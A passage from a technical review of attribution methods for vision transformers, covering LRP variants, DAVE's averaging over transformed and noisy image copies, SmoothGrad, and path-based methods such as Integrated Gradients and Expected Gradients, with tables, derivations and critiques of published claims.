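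The experiments used 565 test images from 50 ImageNet classes with hand-made object masks. Every method with adjustable settings was tuned for localization on 50 other images. Pixel flipping tracks the model's output as the first 20% of pixels are removed in order of their scores. Sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution map when the image changes slightly.

| Method | Share inside object (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
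| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 | 0.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 | 0.597 | 1.12 |
| LRP with γ rule | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 | 0.08 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 | 0.10 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.615 | 7.60 | 1.062 | 0.15 |
| TransMM | 0.533 | 7.62 | 0.525 | 0.03 |
| Routing Game, $\tau=1$ | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 | 0.10 |
| Routing Game, tuned | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 | 0.17 |
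| Routing Game, $\tau=1$, averaged | 0.520 | 7.72 | 0.170 | 4.93 |
| Routing Game, tuned, averaged | 0.698 | 7.80 | 0.441 | 8.66 |

The tuned Routing Game also placed more relevance inside the object than DAVE did. It kept its lead on a second dataset, Pascal VOC, without new tuning, scoring 0.459 against 0.413 for the best baseline there, the first method of Chefer and colleagues.

The version of the Routing Game that reproduces the αβ rule has a share of only 0.509, below SmoothGrad. The high score comes from settings that depart from that rule, including one that replaces the model's attention weights with different ones in the backward pass. These settings concentrate relevance on a few patches but make the map less faithful by the pixel-flipping test, where AttnLRP was best. The Routing Game reached only 6.78 even when tuned for faithfulness. A tuned map may be good for finding the object,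 but it is hard to say which computation it describes.

The framework's maps also depend less on what the model learned than they should. After ViT-B/16's weights were randomized, the maps at $\tau=1$ still had a rank correlation of 0.454 in absolute value with the originals, the highest of any method compared.

The averaged rows are directly relevant to DAVE. They average over 50 copies of the image, rotated by up to 10 degrees, shifted by up to 5% of the image and flipped half of the time, with no added noise. The two rows at $\tau=1$ isolate the effect of averaging because their other settings are the same. Averaging raised the share of relevance inside the object by only 0.011 and made pixel flipping clearly worse. However, it raised a measure of how many of the highest-scoring pixels lie on the object from 0.699 to 0.752. Removing the patch grid may therefore put more of the peaks on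 the object without moving much relevance there.

These results don't apply directly to DAVE. The Routing Game averages finished attribution maps, whereas DAVE averages the effective transformations and then multiplies the average by the original image. DAVE also adds noise and starts from the basic rule instead of the αβ rule. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that averaging improves every relevance map.

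### Relevance for positions

Position embeddings also receive relevance. If an entry of a token is 0.5, with 0.3 from the pixels and 0.2 from the position embedding, the basic rule sends 60% of its relevance to the pixels and 40% to the position embedding. A pixel map omits the 40%. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier LRP methods for transformers violate conservation by ignoring positional encodings, and that they lose a distinct kind of relevance tied to structure and position.

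The conservation check by Ali and colleagues could not have revealed the problem, because they summed the scores over embedding vectors that already included the positions. DAVE's map has the same gap and also omits the biases.

For images, the position scores could form a separate 14×14 map next to the pixel map. Adding them to the pixel scores would restore the total, but it would also give a patch of plain wall a high score just for being in the middle of the picture. A separate map would show whether the model favours objects in the centre, which may be useful to know when most training photographs have centred subjects.

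### Transformers that change their token grid

Many newer vision transformers contain operations that neither conservative propagation nor AttnLRP defined rules for. Swin restricts attention to small windows and shifts them between layers. PVT shrinks the grid of keys and values before attention. MaxViT alternates between local and global attention, and EfficientViT replaces the softmax with linear attention. Swin and PVT also merge neighbouring patches as the network gets deeper.

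Nishankar and colleagues argue that these models arrange the same few operations differently, so that four rules are enough:

| Operation | Examples | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear map | projections, patch merging, pooling | γ rule with $\gamma=0.25$ |
| Bilinear product | attention weights times values | hold one factor fixed and send everything through the other |
| Normalization or gate | LayerNorm, softmax, GELU | detach the denominator or gate |
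| Reindexing | splitting into heads, shifting windows | copy the relevance to the entry's old position |

Patch merging, for example, joins four neighbouring tokens into one long vector (reindexing) and multiplies it by a learned matrix (a linear map). If each step conserves total relevance, so does any sequence of these steps.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) pursues the same goal at a lower level. Its method, DynamicLRP, attaches rules to the elementary operations that a deep learning library records for automatic differentiation. It then goes backward through that record and processes each operation after that operation has received all its relevance from later operations. This avoids having to label the modules of every new model.

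Nishankar and colleagues ran AttnLRP without the extra rules on five such models, using ordinary gradients wherever a rule was missing. The table gives the sum of the pixel scores divided by the logit, a ratio that should be 1. The pointing score is the fraction of 100 images in which the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object.

| Model | Sum, AttnLRP | Sum, HiLRP | Pointing, AttnLRP | Pointing, HiLRP |
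| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The positive and negative scores cancel in a map that sums to zero, so the map can still contain relevance. This cancellation occurs when a normalization layer's denominator stays in the backward pass. It can happen by accident, because some model libraries define special versions of LayerNorm that bypass a correction applied to the standard one, without raising an error. Nishankar and colleagues added a check that stops the program when this occurs.

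Maps whose relevance scores didn't add up to the prediction still highlighted the object most of the time, and on Swin the inflated map localized it slightly better than HiLRP's. Localization scores therefore can't be used to test whether relevance adds up to the prediction.

HiLRP's sums are also far from 1. On EfficientViT-B1, 87% of the logit is unaccounted for at the pixels, so the paper's description of the method as "conservation-valid" overstates the result. Nishankar and colleagues report exact conservation for tokens in a high-precision reference version, and attribute the loss at the pixels to the $\gamma$ rule in the patch embedding and early convolutions. That explanation is incomplete, because the $\gamma$ rule alone keeps the total unchanged. Biases and stabilizers presumably absorb some of the missing relevance. On EfficientViT-B2, the total also grows sharply as $\gamma$ approaches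 zero.

HiLRP has no clear advantage on plain vision transformers. Its pointing score was lower than AttnLRP's on ViT-B (0.70 vs. 0.78) but higher on DeiT-B (0.90 vs. 0.84). The scores are based on 100 images, so the differences amount to eight and six images.

Nishankar and colleagues also prove an equivariance theorem. If shifting the image only shifts the tokens at every depth and leaves the logit unchanged, the relevance map shifts with the image. They consider this condition met in a plain ViT when the image shifts by whole patches, but ViT-B/16 can meet it only roughly because it adds a different position embedding at each location. On Swin-T, shifts by whole windows changed the internal features slightly, and the realigned HiLRP maps had a rank correlation of about 0.90 with the originals, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for gradient maps. The theorem does not cover shifts by a fraction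 of a patch.

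## Averaging over transformed and noisy copies of the image

Without averaging, DAVE would be a form of conservative propagation, and its maps would still show the patch grid and some speckle. DAVE reduces both by averaging the effective transformation over many altered copies of the image. The averaging over noise comes from SmoothGrad, an older method that averages gradients in the same way. The averaging over rotations and shifts is a local version of the Reynolds operator, a standard construction in algebra.

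### SmoothGrad

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, looked at how quickly gradients change from one image to the next. They took a photograph and moved in tiny steps toward a version with a trace of noise, which a person could not tell from the original. Their model, the convolutional network Inception v3, classified every image along the way correctly. But the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely, even relative to the largest derivative in the map. They concluded that the gradient at any one point means less than a local average, and proposed

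$$\hat M(x)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

The maps looked best when $\sigma$ was 10 to 20% of the range between the smallest and largest pixel values, and averaging more than 50 copies hardly changed them. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, since nobody knows the correct map. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad highlighted the object more coherently than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. Adding noise to the training images also reduced the noise in the maps, and combining this with SmoothGrad worked best.

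They were less sure why SmoothGrad works. It helped most when the object stood against a uniform background, so they allowed that noise may simply affect some textures more than others.

### Gaussian averaging as a convolution

Let $K$ be the probability density of the noise. With the substitution $u=x+\varepsilon$, the expected value of SmoothGrad is

$$\mathbb E\left[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\right]=\int\nabla f(u)\,K(u-x)\,du=\nabla(f*K)(x).$$

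The integral is a convolution because a Gaussian is symmetric. It averages the gradients at all images $u$, with weights that decrease with distance from $x$. SmoothGrad therefore estimates the gradient of a smoothed model $f*K$, whose output is the mean output of $f$ over noisy copies of the input.

This convolution runs over the space of images, not over the pixels of the map. SmoothGrad averages each pixel's score only with scores for the same pixel in other copies of the image, so the map can stay sharp, whereas blurring the map would mix each pixel's score with those of its neighbours. SmoothGrad is a low-pass filter in the sense that it removes components that fluctuate quickly as the image changes and keeps those that change slowly.

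Sarpong and Commey point out that only the signed version is the gradient of a smoothed model. Averaging absolute values makes fluctuations accumulate instead of cancelling. For example, if a derivative is 1 for half of the copies and −1 for the other half, the signed average is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 1. Smoothed attributions also typically do not satisfy completeness.

The smoothed model can behave quite differently from the original. Suppose a model outputs 1 when $x>0$ and 0 otherwise. Its gradient at $x=0.1$ is zero, but averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 turns the step into a gradual rise, with a slope of about 2.4 at this input. The slope correctly indicates a nearby threshold, which may be worth knowing, but the original model has no such slope anywhere. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) groups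 SmoothGrad with other methods that explain a smooth surrogate, and calls the surrogate's difference from the original model an explanation gap.

DAVE averages the effective transformation $W$, a linear summary of the model at each image, instead of the gradient. The convolution formula still applies, but the average generally isn't the gradient of a smoothed model or of any other function. For example, if the model is $x_1x_2$ and $x_1$ is held fixed, then $W=(0,x_1)$. No function has this gradient, because the zero first component means the function doesn't depend on $x_1$, so its derivative in $x_2$ can't depend on $x_1$ either.

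Averaging over small noise restores very little of the operator variation that Wróbel and colleagues discarded, although they argue that it restores the stable part. Near the image, $W(x+\varepsilon)$ differs from $W(x)$ by an amount roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, which averages to zero. For GELU at $x=1$, noise of standard deviation 0.5 lowers the average gradient from 1.083 to 1.006 and the average effective weight from 0.841 to 0.814. If averaging restored the missing term, the effective weight would have risen toward the gradient.

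### DAVE's full algorithm

Let $\tau$ be a spatial transformation, such as a rotation, and $\tau^{-1}$ its inverse. DAVE first defines an average over transformations drawn from a distribution $\nu$,

$$W^{\mathrm{eq}}(X)=\int\tau^{-1}\big(W(\tau X)\big)\,d\nu(\tau),$$

then averages this over noise, and finally multiplies by the image:

$$\widetilde W(X)=\mathbb E_{\tau,\varepsilon}\left[\tau^{-1}\big(W(\tau(X+\varepsilon))\big)\right],\qquad \mathrm{DAVE}(X)=\widetilde W(X)\odot X.$$

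The algorithm estimates both averages from the same samples:

1. Draw a transformation and some noise, add the noise to the image and transform the result.
2. Run the detached forward pass and backpropagate from the chosen logit, which gives the effective transformation for this copy.
3. Undo the transformation, so that each score returns to the pixel it belongs to.
4. Repeat, average the results and multiply by the original image.

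The multiplication needs to come last because multiplying each copy's weights by that copy's own pixels before averaging would let the noise in the weights and the noise in the pixels reinforce each other. In the GELU example, this would raise the score from 0.814 to 0.874. The extra 0.06 equals $\sigma^2$ times the average derivative of the gate, so the score would again include a little of the operator variation.

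The last step also makes the map look more detailed than the weights are. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the same averaged weight of 0.5 and values of 0.9 and 0.1. Their scores are 0.45 and 0.05, so the map has a sharp edge that comes entirely from the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues warned about this effect when they discussed multiplying gradients by the image. The multiplication is justified if the scores are meant as contributions to the logit, but the crisp contours in DAVE's published maps are, on their own, weak evidence that the model used those edges.

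### The Reynolds operator and its local version

A collection of transformations forms a group if it contains the inverse of each member and the result of applying any two in turn. The Reynolds operator averages over a whole group with equal weights. Here it acts on a rule $W$ that assigns a map to every image. Each transformation $\tau$ gives a new rule, which transforms the image, computes the map with $W$, and then undoes the transformation on the map. If the new rule equals $W$ for every $\tau$, then $W$ is equivariant.

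Take an image that is a row of four pixels, and let shifts wrap around, so that a pixel leaving on the right comes back on the left. The rule gives a score of 4 to a bright pixel, wherever it is, and adds a fixed grid pattern $(3,1,3,1)$. For a bright pixel in second place, the map is

$$(0,4,0,0)+(3,1,3,1)=(3,5,3,1).$$

Shifting the image one step to the right gives the map $(3,1,7,1)$, which becomes $(1,7,1,3)$ when shifted back. Averaging over all four shifts gives $(2,6,2,2)$. The bright pixel keeps its extra 4 points, and the grid becomes a constant 2. A pattern with a nonzero mean therefore loses its stripes but still adds its mean to every score. A second round of averaging would change nothing, because the rule is now equivariant, so the averaging operator is a projection.

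Averaging over every possible rotation would include upside-down photographs, which the model may well process differently. Wróbel and colleagues therefore draw transformations close to the identity, which leaves the image unchanged. If the image in the four-pixel example stays in place with probability ¾ and moves one step with probability ¼, the grid becomes $(2.5,1.5,2.5,1.5)$. Repeating the average changes the grid again, to $(2.25,1.75,2.25,1.75)$, so the local operator is not a projection.

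It keeps two useful properties. An equivariant part of the rule passes through untouched, because every term in the average is the same. And the rest can't get larger, because the length of an average is never greater than the average of the lengths:

$$\left\|\int \tau\cdot W\,d\nu(\tau)\right\|\le\int\|\tau\cdot W\|\,d\nu(\tau)=\|W\|,$$

where $\tau\cdot W$ is the rule after transforming and undoing. The proof in the preprint establishes no more than this, although Wróbel and colleagues describe the operator as suppressing the non-equivariant part. It could also leave that part exactly as it was. Shifting by two pixels has no effect on the pattern $(3,1,3,1)$, and shifting by 16 or 32 pixels has none on a 16-pixel grid.

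The inequality also assumes that a transformation preserves the length of a map. Flips and wrapped shifts do, since they only rearrange pixels. Rotations on a pixel grid preserve it only approximately, because they interpolate between pixels and push parts of the image outside the frame. A 20-degree rotation pushes out about 12% of a square image.

Equivariance is desirable because a small shift in the input usually doesn't change a model's answer. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, developed this idea for models whose output stays exactly the same under a group of symmetries. If a network detects an abnormal heartbeat wherever it occurs in a recording, shifting the recording should shift the attribution map by the same amount. Existing methods often fail this test. In one example, the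 model gave a transformed picture of a T-shirt exactly the same probability as the original, but the map from Gradient Shap, a gradient-based method, changed. Crabbé and van der Schaar also proposed averaging explanations over symmetries to make them more robust, which is a precedent for DAVE's second step.

However, a vision transformer isn't exactly invariant to shifts or rotations. If a shift lowers the logit from 8 to 6, the model has processed the two images differently, and using an identical map for both doesn't show that difference.

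### How much of the grid survives

A grid with a period of 16 pixels can be approximated by a cosine, $\cos(2\pi p/16)$, at pixel position $p$. DAVE shifts the image by up to a tenth of its width, which is 22.4 pixels either way. The pattern stays put while the image moves, so undoing the shift $s$ moves the pattern instead. With all shifts equally likely, the average is

$$\frac{1}{44.8}\int_{-22.4}^{22.4}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(p+s)}{16}\right)ds=\frac{\sin(2.8\pi)}{2.8\pi}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi p}{16}\right)\approx0.07\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi p}{16}\right).$$

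About 7% of the amplitude remains. Sharper features of the grid correspond to cosines with shorter periods, which shrink to a similar degree. For example, a cosine with a period of 8 pixels keeps about 5% of its amplitude, with its sign reversed. A larger range of shifts isn't always better, because shifts of up to 8 pixels either way cover exactly one period and would remove the pattern completely.

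The calculation also works when the grid multiplies the scores instead of adding to them, as the patch embedding weights do. The image-dependent factor lines up across copies, and the grid factor averages out. This requires the gradient reaching the patches to move with the image, which is only roughly true because each shift cuts the object into patches differently.

Averaging over the same shifts mostly preserves patterns that vary slowly across the image. For example, if the map gives more weight to the centre of the frame, following a cosine with a period of 224 pixels, the average keeps 94% of that pattern. The full Reynolds operator, which averages over all shifts, would remove it. Keeping it may be preferable, since the model could really be biased toward centred objects.

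The 7% figure assumes infinitely many shifts. With 50 random shifts, the typical remaining amplitude is about 16%, and more of it comes from random sampling than from the limited range of shifts. Random sampling is inefficient here, because sixteen shifts along one axis in one-pixel steps would exactly cancel any pattern that repeats every 16 pixels along that axis. Rotations also help, but unevenly. Turning the image by 20 degrees moves a pixel at the middle of an edge by about 39 pixels but doesn't move the central pixel.

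A talk on the method by Wróbel and colleagues presents the assumptions behind this averaging as a working hypothesis about well-trained models. It assumes that the artifacts are fixed in place, that the true attribution moves with the image, and that the local noise has a much higher frequency than the attribution. The patch embedding fits the first assumption well, but outlier tokens don't, because they can move when the image moves.

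### Settings, and how small the alterations are

Wróbel and colleagues use these settings:

| Alteration | Setting |
| --- | --- |
| Horizontal flip | with probability 0.5 |
| Rotation | uniform between −20 and 20 degrees |
| Shift | up to 10% of the image along each axis, wrapped around |
| Noise for B-cos models | added, with standard deviation 0.2 |
| Noise for other models | mixed with the image, $t$ between 0 and 0.5 |
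| Copies | 50 |

The theory requires transformations close to the identity, and a mirror image is not close to the original. Flipping with probability 0.5 is the full Reynolds operator for the group of two transformations, "flip" and "do nothing", so for flips alone the average is an exact projection. Flipping is probably harmless for most photographs, particularly with models that saw flipped images in training. It is harder to defend for a street sign, because mirrored letters no longer provide the same evidence. Wrapped shifts can split an object near the edge between opposite sides of the picture.

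The noise departs much further from the theory. For standard models, Wróbel and colleagues build each copy as

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x+\sqrt{1-(1-t)^2}\;\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

At $t=0.5$ the copy combines the original at half contrast with noise of standard deviation 0.87. If the pixel values have been scaled to variance 1, the copy also has variance 1, and its distance from the original is $\sqrt{2t}$ times the length of the original. At $t=0.5$ this factor is 1, so the copy is as far from the original as a blank grey image is.

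Such copies are common. If $t$ is uniform, the noise exceeds the 0.2 used for B-cos models in 96% of samples and exceeds 0.5 in 73%. How this compares with SmoothGrad depends on preprocessing. For a model that scales pixels to between −1 and 1, a standard deviation of 0.87 is 43% of the range, more than twice the maximum Smilkov and colleagues recommend. With the usual ImageNet normalization, it is about 20% of the range, but the image under the noise has also faded by half.

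Fading the image also makes the convolution formula inexact, because for each $t$ the average is centred on the dimmed image $(1-t)x$ instead of $x$. Wróbel and colleagues call the scheme a multi-scale generalization of the low-pass filter and say they found it more robust for standard models. In the talk they call it a path of noise interpolation, which is a better description because the copies range from the original photograph to a point halfway toward pure noise.

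The preprint tests how well three models tolerate these changes, using 6,000 ImageNet validation images. For noise with a standard deviation between 0 and 2, it measures how much the probability of the target class changes. ViT-B/16 reacted more strongly than DeiT-III. At $t=0.5$, the noise is 1.73 times as strong as the image it covers, which is near the upper end of the tested range. The analysis was supposed to guide the choice of noise level, but the preprint gives the same range of $t$ for all standard models, including the more sensitive ViT-B/16.

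The talk describes the ideal neighbourhood as one in which small alterations preserve the model's output distribution. Many of the noisy copies probably don't meet that standard on ViT-B/16, and a stable output wouldn't make them in-distribution anyway. There are still practical reasons to use strong noise. Weights that persist through it belong to coarse, robust features, and sampling many noise levels avoids having to find the right one for each image. But the resulting map describes the model's behaviour over a wide region, much of it far from photographs, so the preprint's phrase "small input perturbations" is misleading for these settings.

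### Convergence and cost

To choose the number of copies, Wróbel and colleagues tracked how much the running average changed with each new copy, summing the absolute differences over all pixels. The change fell steadily and reached about 1 after 100 copies. They used 50 copies because their evaluation scores did not improve noticeably with more.

The second observation is the better argument. The change in a running average shrinks even when the average is still inaccurate. If $A_n$ is the mean of the first $n$ results $W_1,\dots,W_n$, then

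$$A_n-A_{n-1}=\frac{W_n-A_{n-1}}{n},$$

so each new copy moves the mean by an amount that falls like $1/n$. The error of the mean falls only like $1/\sqrt n$. After 100 copies the remaining error is typically about ten times the latest change. Going from 50 to 100 copies halves the change but reduces the error by just 29%.

Computation grows in proportion to the number of copies, so a DAVE map takes about 50 forward and backward passes. This should take roughly a second per image on ViT-B/16, as SmoothGrad did in *Playing the Network Backward*. That is acceptable for inspecting individual predictions but slow for auditing a million images. Memory use doesn't have to grow with the number of copies, because the algorithm can process them one at a time. The preprint reports memory use proportional to the square root of the number of layers, the same as for the other methods it lists.

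Wróbel and colleagues name the extra computation and the need to choose the transformations by hand as limitations. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) instead avoids sampling by using a formula to soften the network's hard on-off gates during the backward pass. For a single ReLU, averaging over noise also softens the gate. The gate is 0 at $x=-0.1$ and 1 at $x=0.1$, but averaged over noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 it is 0.42 and 0.58. No such formula gives the exact average for a deep network, where noise in the pixels reaches all the gates at once. The paper also found that softening and sampling can complement each other.

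### Evidence for the separate steps

The preprint shows how the map changes as each step is added, but only in pictures. The ICML slides by Wróbel and colleagues add visual comparisons with and without operator variation. Neither gives scores for DAVE with one step switched off, so readers have to infer each step's contribution from other comparisons.

The most informative comparison involves B-cos models. Their built-in explanation is already an effective transformation multiplied by the input, so the difference between it and DAVE comes mainly from the averaging. Wróbel and colleagues measured the share of positive scores that fell in the correct quarter of a grid of four images, and the share inside the box around the labelled object. One of the two models uses a few convolutional layers, called a convolutional stem, in place of the patch embedding.

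| Model | Grid, built-in | Grid, DAVE | Box, built-in | Box, DAVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B-cos ViT | 79.67% | 84.00% | 69.41% | 78.55% |
| B-cos ViT with convolutional stem | 87.66% | 88.43% | 75.61% | 79.63% |

Averaging helped in all four cases, and it helped more on the model without the stem, as we would expect if much of the benefit comes from removing the patch grid. But these models received the mild noise, so the result is little evidence of how averaging performs with the much stronger noise used for standard transformers.

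Noise alone seems to help very little on standard models. SmoothGrad's share of attribution in the correct grid cell was 1.6 percentage points above that of Input×Gradient on ViT-B and 1.5 above on DeiT-III, but slightly below it on DeiT and DINO. DAVE was at least 18 points above Input×Gradient on all four. Detaching alone probably doesn't explain the gap either, because it improved Input×Gradient only slightly on ViT-B in LibraGrad's removal test. Averaging over transformations is therefore the most likely source of the improvement, and it may work well only once the operator variation is gone.

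This explanation is hard to reconcile with the Routing Game, where averaging barely moved relevance onto the object, although that test used whole photographs instead of grids. An ablation of DAVE itself would be more convincing than any of these comparisons. It should be fairly easy to run, since code was to be released upon acceptance, according to the preprint's February 2026 record, and the talk includes a repository address.

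## Reference distributions and integration paths

DAVE averages over copies of one image, and its scores do not sum to the logit or any other definite quantity. Path methods instead move from a reference input to the image in small steps and credit each pixel with the change in the logit that its own change causes. The scores then sum to the difference between the logits of the image and the reference, but they depend on the choice of reference and path. Most later work replaces the single reference or path with a distribution.

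### Integrated Gradients

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan connect the reference $x'$ to the image $x$ by a straight line and define

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

The integral is the pixel's average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the change in the pixel's value from $x'$ to $x$. Completeness follows from the chain rule. As $\alpha$ grows, the logit changes at the rate $\sum_i(x_i-x'_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, so the scores sum to $f(x)-f(x')$.

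Integrated Gradients can credit an input even where the gradient is zero. The function $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x=2$ its gradient is zero, so Input×Gradient gives the input a score of zero. Along the line from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient, ½, by the distance, 2, gives the correct total of 1. For real networks, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradients usually approximate the integral to within 5%, and they advise checking that the scores add up to the difference in output between the baseline and the input.

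Suppose a classifier needs two pieces of evidence and its logit is the smaller of the two, $f(x_1,x_2)=\min(x_1,x_2)$. At the input $(1,3)$ the logit is 1.

| Reference | Logit at the reference | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $(0,0)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $(2,0)$ | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

On the path from $(0,0)$, $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so it receives all the attribution. On the path from $(2,0)$, $x_2$ is smaller for the first half and raises the logit from 0 to 1.5. After that, $x_1$ is smaller and falls from 1.5 to 1, so its attribution is negative. Both references have a logit of 0, so checking the output at the reference would not reveal that the two maps give $x_1$ opposite signs.

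The straight-line path is also a choice. If the inputs move from $(0,0)$ one at a time, whichever moves last gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each input ½, its Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. They prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally, but averages over several paths can also do so.

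### Black pixels and black references

With a black reference, Integrated Gradients gives black pixels a score of zero, as Input×Gradient does, because the factor $x_i-x'_i$ is zero. For example, a one-pixel model with the output $1-x$ produces its highest output, 1, when the pixel is black. Integrated Gradients gives that pixel a score of 0 with a black reference, 0.5 with a mid-grey one and 1 with a white one.

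With a black reference, black pixels receive a score of zero. This is correct as a comparison, because replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing, but it explains little about why the model recognized a black cat, since the comparison ignores the cat's fur. A white reference causes the same problem for white pixels.

Sundararajan and colleagues want a reference that scores near zero for the class and contains no signal. A near-zero score is not enough, because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that its "elephant" score is zero, and an attribution map that used it as the reference would partly describe the microscope. An image of pure noise would meet both conditions as well as a black one does. Sundararajan and colleagues note that black may give cleaner pictures of edges, but this affects presentation and has little to do with what the model computed.

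### Expected Gradients

Erion and colleagues (2021) replaced the single reference with a distribution $D$ of references, usually the training images. Their method, Expected Gradients, computes

$$\phi_i=\mathbb E_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\right].$$

Each sample needs one reference, one random position on the line and one gradient. The scores now satisfy

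$$\sum_i\phi_i=f(x)-\mathbb E_{x'\sim D}\left[f(x')\right],$$

exactly in expectation and approximately for a finite sample. For the class "ambulance", the last term is the average ambulance logit over the reference photographs, so the map divides up the amount by which this photograph exceeds the average.

Using a set of references removes the blind spot because a pixel rarely matches all of them. In the darkness example, the black pixel scores 0.5 when half the references are black and half are white. The references are also real photographs, but the method takes most of its gradients at blends of a reference and $x$, which are not. For example, the image halfway between a beach and an ambulance looks like a double exposure of the two.

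Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) observed in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* that Expected Gradients often gives too much weight to irrelevant background. One likely reason is that a background pixel nearly always differs from the corresponding pixel in a random photograph, so any stray gradient there produces a score. These stray scores should partly cancel as the number of samples grows, and Yang and colleagues did find that the method improved with more samples.

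### Local references

Yang and colleagues also object that distant references make attributions reflect model behaviour unrelated to the image. In their example, the output is $x_1+3x_2$ when neither input exceeds 1 and $3x_1+x_2$ when both do, so the weights are 3 and 1 at both $(1.5,1.5)$ and $(4,4)$. But Integrated Gradients from $(0,0)$ gives attributions of $(2.5,3.5)$ at the first point and $(10,6)$ at the second, which reverses the ranking of the inputs. With a nearby reference that differs from each point by the same amount in both inputs, the attributions have a ratio of 3 to 1 at both points.

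One method finds nearby references for a photograph among training images that produce similar outputs. It computes the logits of all training images, groups the images by the similarity of their logits, and draws 20 representative images from the photograph's group. It uses the Expected Gradients formula, with this group in place of the whole training set.

On ResNet-34, Yang and colleagues' method scored 0.547 in an insertion test (higher is better) over all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, against 0.526 for Expected Gradients and 0.489 for Integrated Gradients. They describe the improvement as consistent, but in the deletion test (lower is better) on the same network, the plain gradient scored 0.175, much better than their method's 0.257. They did not test the method on transformers.

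The groups are also not very local, since ResNet-34 has only seven for 1,000 classes, or about 143 classes per group on average. But if the groups were so narrow that an ambulance was compared only with other ambulances with similar logits, there would be almost no difference in logits to divide among the features, and shared features such as the roof lights would get little credit for the label.

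### Sampled paths

Jeon, Jeong and Choi (2023), in *Beyond Single Path Integrated Gradients for Reliable Input Attribution*, keep one reference and average over random paths. Each input follows its own timetable,

$$\gamma_i(t)=x'_i+F_i(t)\,(x_i-x'_i),$$

where $F_i$ rises from 0 to 1 in random jumps. To draw the jumps, they break a random piece off a stick of length 1, then a piece off what remains, and so on. The length of each piece is the size of a jump, and each jump happens at a random time. One setting controls how large the pieces tend to be. With many small pieces the path approaches the straight line. At the other extreme the whole stick is one piece, so every pixel switches from the reference to its final value at a random moment, and the average over paths becomes the Shapley value.

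Attributions along every such path satisfy completeness with the same total, so their average does too. Each pixel's score varies with the path, and Jeon and colleagues use this variation to estimate the probability that a pixel is among the highest-scoring.

On VGG-16, a convolutional network, averaging over paths raised the insertion score from 0.096 for Integrated Gradients to 0.443 and lowered the deletion score from 0.036 to 0.019. Large jumps made the attribution scores on the object less noisy but left a checkered pattern in the background. Black pixels still receive zero attribution with a black reference, because the path's schedule only multiplies the difference between the pixel and the reference, which is zero.

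### Reveal-IG

Expected Gradients and sampled paths evaluate the model at single images and average afterwards. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, instead make the average part of the function they explain. Their method, Reveal-IG, replaces each image on the path with a distribution of images and follows the expected logit

$$G(\mu,\sigma)=\mathbb E_{z\sim q}\left[f(z)\right],\qquad q(z)=\prod_i\mathcal N(z_i;\,\mu_i,\sigma_i^2).$$

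Every colour value of every pixel has its own mean and standard deviation. The path starts at $\mu_i=0$ and $\sigma_i=1$, which after normalization roughly match the average and spread of pixel values in ImageNet. The distribution then narrows around the input image, ending at $\mu_i=x_i$ and $\sigma_i=0.25$. This leaves light noise with a standard deviation of about 6% of the range from black to white.

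With $\ell_i=\log\sigma_i^2$, the score is the sum of two integrals along the path,

$$a_i=\int\frac{\partial G}{\partial\mu_i}\,d\mu_i\;+\;\int\frac{\partial G}{\partial\ell_i}\,d\ell_i .$$

The first term credits a pixel while its mean moves toward the true value, and the second credits it while its uncertainty shrinks. To estimate both, Murphy and Shrestha draw noise $\varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$, set $z_i=\mu_i+\sigma_i\varepsilon_i$ and backpropagate, which gives

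$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial\mu_i}=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\right],\qquad \frac{\partial G}{\partial\ell_i}=\frac12\,\mathbb E\left[\sigma_i\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\right].$$

The first expectation is SmoothGrad's averaged gradient, taken around every point on the path. The method uses 50 steps, with 10 noisy images per step.

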